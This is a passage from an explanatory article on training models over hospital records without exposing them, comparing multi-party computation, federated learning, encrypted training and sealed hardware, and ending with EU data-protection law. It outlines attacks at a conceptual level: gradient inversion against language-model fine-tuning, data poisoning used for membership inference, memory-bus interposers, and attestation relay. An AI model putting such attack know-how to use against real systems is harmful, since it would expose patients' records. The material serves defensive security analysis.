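2. Each server computes 30 × (its share of v) + 8 × (its share of u) + (its share of z). Server A also adds 30 × 8 = 240. Server A gets 31,561, or 561, and B gets 8,069, or 69.
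3. The new shares add up to 630, which is 42 × 15.

This works because (30 + u)(8 + v) = 240 + 30v + 8u + uv. The servers see 30 and 8, which reveal nothing about 42 and 15 as long as u and v stay secret. Anyone who knows that u is 12 can add 30 and recover the 42. The two servers can make the triples together using cryptography, which is slow, or a third machine, called a dealer, can give each server its shares of them. The dealer must then keep u and v secret from both servers.

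Three servers can multiply without triples. The hospital splits each number into three shares and gives each server a different pair, so that for each product of two shares, some server holds both. But any two servers could combine their shares and read the data.

### A gradient step on shares

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) trained models this way on two servers. The simplest is linear regression, whose step is

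new w = w − α(x·w − y)x

This needs only sums and products. For the patient from section 3, who has two measurements, the servers do two multiplications for the prediction and two for the gradient, and end up with shares of the new weights.

The servers store fractions as scaled whole numbers, as CKKS does. After a multiplication, each server drops the surplus digits from its own share, and the combined result is almost always off by at most one unit in the last digit. This method has no levels to use up, so training can continue without bootstrapping.

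Logistic regression also needs the sigmoid function. Mohassel and Zhang found that a polynomial needed degree 10 or more to approach the accuracy of the real sigmoid. They replaced the sigmoid with a function that is 0 below −1/2, 1 above 1/2, and a straight line in between. The servers run a separate protocol to determine which piece applies, and the result stays secret-shared too. The function's output is always between 0 and 1, whereas the polynomial in section 3 can return −8.2 as a probability.

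Training a logistic regression on 60,000 images of digits took 29 seconds, including the time to generate the triples. Training a small neural network took 21,000 seconds, or almost six hours. For comparison, a single step of Zhou and colleagues' encrypted logistic regression took 350 seconds on about 100 such images, including the work for differential privacy.

### Language models

The recent results use RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers. Those in the table come from training it on only 32 film reviews to judge whether a review is positive.

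*SecP-Tuning* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a prompt, a short series of lists of numbers placed in front of each text. Two servers run the model on shares. The data owner combines their answers, computes the loss on its own machine, and chooses the next prompt by guided trial and error. The servers don't have to compute gradients, but the owner has to stay online.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole LoRA training step, including the gradients, on shares. One of its two parties is the data owner. The other owns the LoRA matrices, which adapt a public pretrained model. A dealer supplies the triples.

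| System | What it trains | Network | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, as measured in *SecP-Tuning* | All the weights | 3 Gbps | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |
| *SecP-Tuning* | A prompt | 3 Gbps | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB |
| *VeilTune* | LoRA matrices in 8 layers | 3 Gbps | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB per party |
| *VeilTune* | The same | 200 Mbps | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB per party |

*VeilTune*'s figures don't include preparing the triples, which adds about a quarter to the traffic. Its model reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the same training without protection.

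That accuracy depends on a check for faulty updates. Dropping digits from shares occasionally fails and throws a value off by about four billion. The parties therefore check, still on shares, whether any gradient entry is implausibly large, and multiply the update by a secret 0 if so or 1 if not. Neither party learns which updates were cancelled. On restaurant and shop reviews averaging 100 tokens, the check cancelled about half of the updates. On another task, accuracy without the check was 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

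On the 100-token reviews, *VeilTune* needed about 9 seconds per text per step on two GPUs, compared with 41 seconds for *FELID*, which trains a model with only two layers on 128-token texts. But each party has to move 4.3 GB per text per step. At 9 seconds, the paraphrase job from section 4 would take about two days instead of 8.7, and each party would move about 80 TB. Over the slower network in the table, the job would take about three weeks.

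*PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) directly compared multi-party computation with encrypted training by using each to train a small network on a transformer's features, and multi-party computation was much faster. Letting the parties see the labels made it about three times faster still, but for a readmission model the labels are part of what the hospital wants to hide. Encrypted training sends less data, up to 66 times less than multi-party systems when Schneider and colleagues trained on handwritten digits.

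*VeilTune* also gives the finished LoRA matrices only to their owner. If a hospital took part, that owner would be the company it was hiding its records from, and the company could use the attacks in section 6 against the hospital's patients.

### Who runs the other server?

The two servers could read the hospital's records by adding their shares together, and the protocol would keep no trace of it. Every two-server system therefore relies on the assumption that the servers do not collude.

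Papers usually justify the assumption that servers won't collude by pointing to the servers' interests. *P²RAG* (2026) repeats the usual reasons: collusion may be too expensive, illegal or bad for business, and intruders who separately breach the two systems may be unable to coordinate. *Pura* (2025) argues that competing cloud companies would not collude because each would be giving evidence to a rival. *Silent Guardians* (2026) points to schemes that make collusion unprofitable for rational servers, although penalties work only if the collusion is detected.

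These arguments are reasonable for two rival companies deciding whether to trade data, but weaker in other cases. A hospital can test them with a few questions.

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who rents one machine from each of several cloud companies. Because the developer controls all the machines, an intruder who steals the developer's credentials gets every share of the data. Similarly, if the hospital lets its provider arrange the second server, it is back to trusting one company.

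Two American cloud companies would both have to comply with valid American court orders, so a French hospital worried about the CLOUD Act would gain little from splitting its data between them. It would gain more from using one American and one French company. Section 10 covers how the law treats split data.

**Do they run the same software?** *SecP-Tuning* and *VeilTune* both build on CrypTen, an open-source library, and a flaw in shared code could expose both halves of the data at once. Dauterman and colleagues propose using sealed hardware to let outsiders check which code each server runs, but say this does not protect against bugs in the code.

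Some systems do use two servers run by independent organisations. Dauterman and colleagues report that Firefox collects usage statistics with one server of its own and one run by ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt certificates. ISRG and the US National Institutes of Health did the same for Covid-19 exposure notifications. These systems compute totals, which is far simpler than training a model, but they were still hard to set up because two organisations with different release processes had to test and debug together.

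The hospital could also run one of the servers itself, so that the servers couldn't collude without it. But in *SecureML*, each server does about twice the matrix multiplication of ordinary training, so a hospital that can run a server could train the model alone in less time. Sharing the training makes sense only if the other party also has something to keep secret, such as another hospital's records or a company's model.

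The servers also have to follow the protocol. Server A can turn 42 into 43 by adding 1 to its share, and *SecP-Tuning* notes that protecting against this kind of cheating adds far more overhead.

### Records that stay at home

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to each hospital. Each hospital computes a gradient or runs a few training steps on its own records, then sends back the result but not the records. The coordinator combines the results into a new model and starts another round.

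Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that gradients can reveal the records anyway. Take section 3's patient again, with x = (1, 2), y = 1 and p = 0.6225. Most models also have a bias, a weight that is added without multiplying it by any measurement. The gradients are

for the weights: (p − y)x = (−0.3775, −0.755)

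for the bias: p − y = −0.3775

The coordinator divides the first by the second and gets the complete record, (1, 2). The minus sign shows that the patient came back to hospital.

With many patients in a mini-batch, this division gives only a weighted mixture of their records, but larger models have more structure to exploit. The gradient of each attention layer's query weights is built from combinations of the layer's inputs. If every column has a zero in third place, for example, then a word represented by (0, 0, 1) was almost certainly not in the text. An earlier attack, DAGER, tested possible words one by one in this way, but a little noise in the gradients defeats it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a guessed text gradually until it fits the gradients. On a model that reads whole texts at once, it scored about 60% on a measure of word overlap with the original,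 using gradients covering up to 16 passages. On Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, it scored over 70% even with noise added in the style of differential privacy, at a standard deviation of up to 0.001.

LoRA reduces what the hospitals send. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports that the success of these attacks depends closely on how many trained weights the coordinator sees, but it still reconstructs images from LoRA updates with the help of an image generator. Reconstruction is easier for a malicious coordinator. The attack in *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) tampers with the pretrained model before the participants download it, so that the coordinator can solve for the training data directly from the LoRA gradients.

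Sharing updates repeatedly leaks more about a client's training data. *HE-OFT* cites a membership inference attack that identifies 0.18% of training records from a single snapshot and 25.3% from a client's updates over many rounds, while wrongly flagging one in a thousand records outside the training set.

### Hiding the updates in a sum

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates, so the hospitals can hide the individual ones. This is secure aggregation. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 7 and 3. The first and second agree on a secret random number, 20, the first and third on 4, and the second and third on 11. In each pair, one hospital adds the number and the other subtracts it:

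- The first sends 5 + 20 + 4 = 29.
- The second sends 7 − 20 + 11 = −2.
- The third sends 3 − 4 − 11 = −12.

The masks cancel, and the coordinator gets the correct total of 15. Phong and colleagues achieve the same thing by encrypting the updates, so the server can add them but not read them.

A total can still leak information about the individual updates in it. *SOMP* (2026) separates and reconstructs several texts from their combined gradient. Hospitals can also work together to expose another's update. If three hospitals' updates add up to 15, and the second and third contributed 10 of that, those two can subtract their share and learn that the first hospital's update was 5. A coordinator that invented the second and third hospitals could do the same.

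A malicious coordinator could also send the first hospital the real model and the others a version whose units never switch on. The others' gradients would be zero, so the total would be the first hospital's update alone. The hospitals can prevent this by comparing fingerprints of the models they received. That check would miss a tampered model sent to everyone, as in *MineGrad*, though the masks would still mix the hospitals' data.

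LoRA creates another difficulty because it represents the change to the model as the product of two small matrices. If one hospital's factors are 2 and 3 and another's are 4 and 1, the products are 6 and 4, which average 5. Averaging the factors first gives 3 and 2, whose product is 6. Standard secure aggregation can only add, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed SecLoRA, which uses a new form of functional encryption to combine the products exactly. The coordinator could also do the adding inside sealed hardware (see section 9).

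### One round, and a model nobody can read

Section 2 described splitting a secret key so that several hospitals have to cooperate to decrypt anything. *HE-OFT* uses such a key to avoid both the repeated rounds and the decrypted model.

Every client starts from the same public pretrained model. It fine-tunes LoRA matrices and a final layer on its own records, without encryption, and keeps the matrices. It then encrypts the change in its final layer and uploads it once. The server averages the changes for each class, weighted by how many examples of that class each client had. If one hospital has 30 readmitted patients and a change of 0.4, and another has 10 and a change of 0.8, the average is (30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8)/40 = 0.5. The server computes the average on ciphertexts, and nobody ever decrypts the result.

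To use the model, a client encrypts the features of a new case. The server finds the highest-scoring class under encryption, and the other clients help convert the answer so that only the client that asked can read it.

The tests used ten clients. The text tasks were to classify news articles (AG-News), questions (TREC), encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) and bank customers' requests (Banking77). CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

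| Task | Classes | One client alone | *HE-OFT* | Merged model, decrypted | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 47.5 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 92.1 |
| TREC | 6 | 40.0 | 60.7 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 45.1 | 78.9 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 24.9 | 68.5 | 76.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 19.7 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 89.3 |

*HE-OFT* scores 61 to 79 per cent, against 20 to 48 for a client alone, but the test setting favours cooperation. Each client was deliberately given examples from only a few classes, and a client cannot learn to recognise classes missing from its data. Every hospital has both patients who came back and patients who did not, so a hospital working alone would probably do much better than these clients. With the DBpedia classes spread more evenly, *HE-OFT* reached 97 per cent. The last column shows how much accuracy the clients lose by not pooling their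 data.

Each answer takes 56 to 255 seconds with a GPU doing the bootstrapping, and the tested version needs all ten clients online every time. That might be acceptable for a decision made once per patient, at discharge.

The security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, because the clients cannot check what they are helping to decrypt (section 2). The proof does allow the server to share what it sees with all but one of the clients. The tested version adds far less noise to the decryption shares than the proof requires, which exposes the key in the way section 5 described. The designers estimate that a client working with the server could recover the key by repeating one query about 500,000 times. They recommend refusing duplicate queries and adding more noise, though still less than the proof requires.

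### Bad data that nobody can inspect

A contributor can damage, or "poison", a shared model with false data or a false update. Suppose nine hospitals send an update of 0.5 for some weight and the tenth sends 100. The average is 10.45, which would ruin the model. A coordinator that can see the updates could take the median instead, which is 0.5. The server in *HE-OFT* cannot inspect or compare the uploads, so it cannot discard the 100. *HE-OFT* proves that a cheating client learns little about the others' data, but it does not claim that the model will be correct.

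The contributors can attach proofs that their hidden values lie in an agreed range. According to *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, the Prio system that Firefox uses is limited to this kind of check. A range check would stop the 100, but it would miss the update from a hospital that had reversed all its labels, because that update would be of ordinary size but point in the wrong direction. The paper proposes a stronger filter run by two non-colluding servers, but this filter reveals how similar the contributors' updates are.

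Poisoning can also expose other people's records. In the toy model from section 6, Anna Keller's line in the hospital's notes contains the word "hepatitis". After ten passes, the loss on that word is 0.10 if her line is in the data and 0.69 if it is not. Another contributor then adds one false line, "Anna Keller, follow-up for asthma". If her real line is present, the two lines push the weight equally in opposite directions, so it stays at 0 and the loss is 0.69. If her real line is absent, the false line pushes the weight to −2.26 and the loss rises to 2.36. The gap between the two cases grows from 0.59 to 1.67, so the contributor can tell much more easily whether Keller was a patient.

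This example uses a model with one weight, and the effect may be weaker in a large model. But the false line looks like any other, and when the inputs are hidden, nobody else can search for it. Differential privacy still helps, because it limits what the model reveals about Keller whatever data the other contributors submit.

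## Can sealed hardware give the same protection at normal speed?

Sealed hardware trains at close to normal speed, but its protection is weaker. In one 2026 test on eight GPUs, training took 11 to 24% longer than usual, whereas encrypted training is roughly 100,000 times slower. But the records are readable inside the chips, and researchers have broken the seal with devices costing less than $1,000. These attacks require physical access to the server, which the provider has.

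Sealed hardware was one of the four options that Rivest and colleagues gave the loan company in 1978. They described a computer in which data is readable only inside the processor. The modern version is the trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a machine meant to keep its contents from the machine's operator.

### Isolated memory and signed reports

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs these virtual machines, can normally read their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, for which the processor encrypts whatever the machine writes to the memory chips, using a key that the hypervisor never gets. According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the customer no longer has to trust the provider's operating system, hypervisor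 or boot firmware.

The client also has to know that it is dealing with such a machine, and attestation provides the evidence. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded at launch and signs a report containing it, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the provider changes the training program to copy the records to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the hospital can refuse to continue. The hospital must know the correct fingerprint beforehand, so someone it trusts has to inspect the program.

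The machine receives the data key only after this check succeeds. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a key broker, a service that stores a disk's passphrase and releases it only after verifying the virtual machine's identity. The hospital should run the broker itself, because a provider that runs the broker also holds the key.

### From upload to finished model

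A complete training job goes as follows:

1. The hospital encrypts its records with an ordinary cipher and uploads them.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine with the training program, and the GPU starts in its own confidential mode.
3. The hospital receives one signed report about the virtual machine and another about the GPU. It checks both, then sends the data key over an encrypted connection.
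4. The virtual machine decrypts the records in its protected memory. It groups them into mini-batches, encrypts each one again and sends it to the GPU.
5. The GPU decrypts the mini-batch and computes the gradients on readable numbers.
6. If there are several GPUs, they encrypt their gradients and exchange them.
7. The virtual machine encrypts the finished model with the hospital's key and returns it.

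Steps 4 and 6 need encryption because someone could tap the wires between the chips. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that the design trusts only the processor and GPU packages. The GPU's memory is inside its package, so data there counts as protected.

### How much slower is it?

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same training jobs run on the same eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with the protection on and off.

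| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, split into specialised parts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations inside each GPU were unaffected, and all the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells services of this kind. They assumed the system was secure and did not time attestation or virtual machine start-up.

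Their tests also used only a single server. Confidential GPUs cannot use the usual direct route to the network card, so data sent to another server has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. A training run across hundreds of servers would probably slow down more than their tests showed.

An earlier study by Lee and colleagues found much larger slowdowns. Training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long as normal on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model. The GPUs add up their gradients by passing partial sums around a ring, encrypting and decrypting at every hop. With n GPUs, each GPU does 4(n − 1) of these operations per exchange. GPT-2-XL makes 142 exchanges per training step, so each of the four GPUs does 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per step. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown to a factor of three.

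But NVIDIA had not released the software for this setup, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own programs. Asad and Grunseid used NVIDIA's real encryption, and their figures are the better guide to current hardware.

Training on a single GPU involves no gradient exchange. Asad and Grunseid tested a single GPU only on prediction, where the slowdown was under 1% with well-configured software and 35 to 39% with the standard version. For training, NVIDIA reported a drop in speed of about 40% in 2023 with an image-recognition model. A language model should lose less, because its mini-batches are far smaller than batches of photographs. The paraphrase job from section 4 takes *FELID* 8.7 days under encryption, while the training itself would take seconds in a confidential virtual machine.

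### What the client now has to trust

In encrypted training, a provider would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to read the records. With sealed hardware, the machine holds the records in readable form, and the hospital relies on the people and companies that built it. The manufacturer must have designed the isolation correctly and kept its signing keys safe. The firmware, the chip's built-in software, must have no exploitable bugs, and the attested program must do only what the hospital agreed to. The hospital can inspect the program, but it has to take most of the rest on trust.

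A client also has to worry about every chip of the same type, not just the one it rents. The blogger deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit* that the provider decides which machine runs which job. If someone extracts the secrets of one processor, the provider can send a chosen client's job to that processor.

In return, the client gets several things that encrypted training cannot offer. The program can use the exact softmax, stop when the loss stops falling, and clip gradients with ordinary arithmetic. In federated learning, a coordinator can add up the hospitals' updates inside sealed hardware and still discard the absurd update of 100 from section 8. The hardware's attestation report also identifies the program that ran, with a tiny fraction of the computation that the proofs in section 5 require. Like those proofs, it does not rule out a backdoor in the program.

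However, a program that works on readable data can leave traces of what the data contains. Encrypted training does the same work whatever the records contain (section 2), but an ordinary program's work can vary with the data. For example, it may look up each word of a clinical note at a different memory address. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that lets the host's software follow the memory accesses of an Intel TDX machine without anyone opening the server. AMD considers such techniques outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA disables precise GPU timers in confidential mode to reduce leaks of this kind.

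### Attacks on the memory bus

Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Devices costing $50 to $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, which protects single programs; Battering RAM also broke AMD SEV-SNP |
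| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel's attestation, and through it NVIDIA's; signing keys on AMD machines |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Secrecy and attestation on Intel TDX; also interferes with AMD machines |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the prices for the first pair. WireTap only monitored the traffic, while Battering RAM also tampered with it.

The *TEE.fail* attack works because of a trade-off in the memory encryption. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel simplified the encryption so that it could cover up to a terabyte of memory. The same value at the same address now always produces the same ciphertext, so the scheme would fail the guessing game in section 2.

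To sign a report, the processor picks a secret number k for that signature. It fills a table with precomputed values, then uses the entries that correspond to successive pieces of k. Suppose k is 27, or 01 10 11 in binary, and the processor handles two bits at a time. The attacker records the ciphertexts of the four table entries, sees the processor use entries 1, 2 and 3, and so learns k.

Knowing k for one signature reveals the signing key d. The signature on a message with fingerprint h consists of two numbers, r and s, and

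d = (s × k − h) / r (modulo a large prime)

With toy numbers modulo 97, let s = 82, h = 20 and r = 5. Then 82 × 27 − 20 = 2,194, which leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 97, and 60 / 5 gives d = 12.

Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With it they could sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA report from another machine as their own, and ran GPU jobs unprotected while passing the check. A hospital relying on that check would have sent its data key to an unprotected server.

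*DDRop*, published in September 2026, describes an attack that makes the memory ignore selected writes. If the processor replaces a 5 with a 0 and the board discards the write, the next read returns the old 5, correctly encrypted, and the processor can't detect that the value is out of date.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used this against the tables that decide which memory each virtual machine may reach. Intel's firmware clears a new table by writing empty entries. The board dropped those writes, which left entries the attacker had prepared, and the attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any part of the memory. The attack had two uses:

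- **Reading a client's data.** The attacker scrambles the settings of the client's machine. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read everything. Afterwards the attacker restores the old settings, and the client's reports look normal.
- **Forging a report.** The attacker gives its own virtual machine the fingerprint of a legitimate program. This also works in Intel's stronger memory-protection mode, which stops the first attack.

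Someone has to install the board once, which takes minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software, and the design files are public.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Clients usually check the report while setting up the connection that will carry the data key. The connection uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and combining it with this check is called attested TLS. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that an attacker can silently redirect such a connection to another machine.

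One of the two attacks is diversion, in which the client reaches a real protected machine that belongs to someone else. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces this to designs, including one from Intel, that replace the server's certificate with the attestation report. The report shows what the server is running, but without the certificate the client can't tell whose server it has reached.

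In a relay attack, the attacker stands between the client and the genuine machine and passes off that machine's report as its own. This is easy if the report is tied only to a random number chosen by the client, because the attacker can forward the number to the machine and return its report. Slides by Sardar (2026) also cover reports that contain the server's public key, in which case the attacker needs the matching private key too.

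Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of tying the report to the connection. Four use a single value, such as the server's public key or a random number from the client, and three combine several values. They used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to prove that none of the seven prevents relay attacks.

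All seven lack the secret that the two ends of a connection work out together. An attacker between the client and the genuine machine would share a different secret with each, say 31 with the client and 58 with the machine. A report tied to 58 would then fail when the client checks it against 31. Sardar and colleagues therefore recommend requesting the report after the connection is in place, because the secret exists by then.

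The official vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is narrower than the headline suggests. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system. The attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key, through physical access or by exploiting leaks from the processor. Sardar and colleagues add that the key could leak if the machine generated it from poor random numbers.

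The same weakness affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and software from Privasys. *TLS and TEEs*, a post on Cocos AI's site, acknowledges the finding. Privasys switched to performing attestation after the connection is set up. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's system and Contrast as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) described the problem as limited to earlier versions of Contrast.

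Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, responds for Anjuna, another vendor, that the researchers broke one way of building the connection and left the hardware intact. This is fair, and software can fix the flaw. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, attest the server's contribution to the connection secret and hold back outgoing data until the check succeeds. But such software fixes don't help if the attacker can forge the report, as in *TEE.fail* and *DDRop*.

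### "Out of scope"

The manufacturers do not dispute the memory-bus attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a firmware update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

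This reply is reasonable if the client trusts the provider and fears outsiders. A criminal who breaks into the provider's network remotely can't install a circuit board, and large data centres guard their buildings well.

It is much weaker when the provider is the party the client wants to keep out. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the hypervisor, so it has everything *DDRop* needs except the $159 board. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and physical access compelled by law enforcement as risks. The French hospital from section 1 worries about this kind of order. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, who told The Register that confidential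 computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

Sealed hardware still makes it harder for the provider to read the data. An administrator can read records on an ordinary server with a few commands, but reading them on a sealed one requires obtaining a special device, opening the right server and running a complicated attack. A company would find it hard to do that by accident or to explain it afterwards. This may be enough to deter a large provider with a reputation to protect, but the client is then partly relying on that reputation again.

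Some proposals try to show that a machine is in a safe place. Chuang and colleagues report that several services now check the hardware's location or accept only listed processors. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation vouches that it owns the machine and keeps it where nobody can tamper with it. These checks can expose a hobbyist who runs a "protected" server at home, but they don't protect a hospital from its provider, because the provider would be the one vouching.

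### Which one to choose

The table compares what each method does against the attackers a hospital might worry about.

| Attacker | Encrypted training | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator or intruder using only software | Keeps the records secret | Keeps them secret unless the chip, firmware or program leaks |
| Technician with access to the server | Keeps the records secret | Fails against the published attacks |
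| Government with an order to the provider | Keeps the records secret | Depends on whether the order can compel physical access |
| Someone with the manufacturer's signing keys | Keeps the records secret | Fails, because they can forge reports |
| Provider that runs the wrong program | Does not detect it | Detects it if the report is genuine |

Encrypted training is the better choice if the hospital needs a small model, such as a logistic regression on blood results, and wants to keep its data from the provider or a government that can give the provider orders. Sealed hardware is better if the main danger is stolen passwords or curious administrators. It is also the only one of the two that can finish training a model with billions of weights, and it is clearly safer than an ordinary rented server.

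Homomorphic ciphertexts stay at risk for as long as the provider keeps them. With sealed hardware, someone who discovers a chip flaw next year normally can't use it against a job that finished this year, because the readable records and the memory's keys are gone. But a forged report exposes the records immediately.

A client with a small model can also combine the two methods by running encrypted training inside a confidential virtual machine. The report identifies the program that processed the ciphertexts, which encryption alone cannot do. If someone breaks the chip's security, the hospital can no longer be sure it got the right model, but the records stay encrypted.

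## How does the law treat data a provider holds but cannot read?

In most cases, the law treats a provider that holds encrypted records without the key much as if it could read them. In the European Union and under US health law, a cloud company that trains a model on a hospital's encrypted records needs the same kind of contract as one that trains on readable files. Encryption matters mainly after a breach, in a transfer abroad, or when a foreign court sends the provider an order. Neither EU data-protection law nor US health law requires encrypted training. The most explicit legal recognition of it comes from a US national-security rule.

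### Personal data, but for whom?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Here the hospital is the controller and the provider is normally its processor.

The GDPR also defines pseudonymisation. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* explains that pseudonymised data cannot be linked to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation keeps separately and protects. If the hospital replaces "Anna Keller" with "patient 4417" and locks away the list of names, it has pseudonymised her record. Encrypting the whole record hides far more, but the legal structure is similar, with the secret key taking the place of the list.

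The ciphertexts are personal data for the hospital because it has the key. Whether they are personal data for the provider depends on whose ability to decrypt them counts. If anyone's ability counts, they stay personal data until every copy of the key is gone. If only the provider's own ability counts, they may fall outside the GDPR once they reach the provider.

European regulators first leaned towards the stricter view. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) consists of the heads of the national data protection authorities and the supervisor for the EU institutions (National Law Review). In January 2025 it announced draft guidelines on pseudonymisation (EDPB, 2025). Their main legal point, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), is that pseudonymised data remain personal if additional information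 could link them back to an individual.

Eight months later, the EU's highest court took a more flexible view. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them. Some of the writers complained, and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor sided with them.

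The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case on 4 September 2025. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data for every person in every case, because pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, so the SRB had to give its commenters that information whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court sent the case back to the lower court for a new decision.

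The ruling concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR has identical definitions. Deloitte could read the comments, but a provider that holds CKKS ciphertexts cannot read the data, so it seems to have a much stronger case that it holds no personal data. The hospital would still have to tell its patients about the provider.

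### Why the provider is still a processor

The EDPB ruled out most of that argument in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The EDPB accepts that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But an organisation that works on someone else's behalf has to take that other party's perspective. If the data are personal for a hospital, they are also personal for the company it hires to process them.

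The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency must treat the records as personal data because the retailer can identify the customers. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing, and that the law is meant to place some duties directly on processors.

A provider could object that the GDPR defines a processor as someone who processes *personal data* for a controller, so the EDPB assumes what it needs to prove. It could add that the Court of Justice described Deloitte as a company that the SRB had tasked with a valuation, which sounds like work on the SRB's behalf, but still allowed that the comments might be anonymous to Deloitte. The EDPB's reading is more convincing as policy, because without it a hospital could send unreadable records to a company with no legal duty to keep them available or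 report their loss. The reading comes from a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, and the courts will ultimately decide the question.

The hospital's duties are nearly the same whether or not the EDPB is right, because the records are personal data for the hospital. It must choose a reliable processor and sign a contract with it. If the EDPB is right, the provider must also keep records of its processing, secure the ciphertexts, and tell the hospital about breaches.

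Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk, given the state of the art and the cost, and names encryption as an example. A regulator could hardly demand encrypted fine-tuning of a language model, because it is so slow. Demanding encrypted training for a logistic regression on a few blood results would be more reasonable, though the hospital could reply that a sealed machine does the same training in seconds.

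Encryption also reduces the consequences of a breach, because under Article 34 the controller doesn't have to notify the people affected if the stolen data were unintelligible to whoever took them. If intruders copied the ciphertexts from the provider but the key stayed safe, the hospital probably wouldn't have to notify 50,000 patients.

### A provider that works for itself

If the provider keeps the hospital's ciphertexts and uses them to benchmark its new chips, it is pursuing its own purposes, so its own perspective counts. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to do with them.

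For such a holder, the data are anonymous only if the chance of identifying anyone is insignificant, given all the means it is reasonably likely to use. With 128-bit security and the key locked away at the hospital, ciphertexts seem to pass easily. The draft guidelines still leave several ways to fail:

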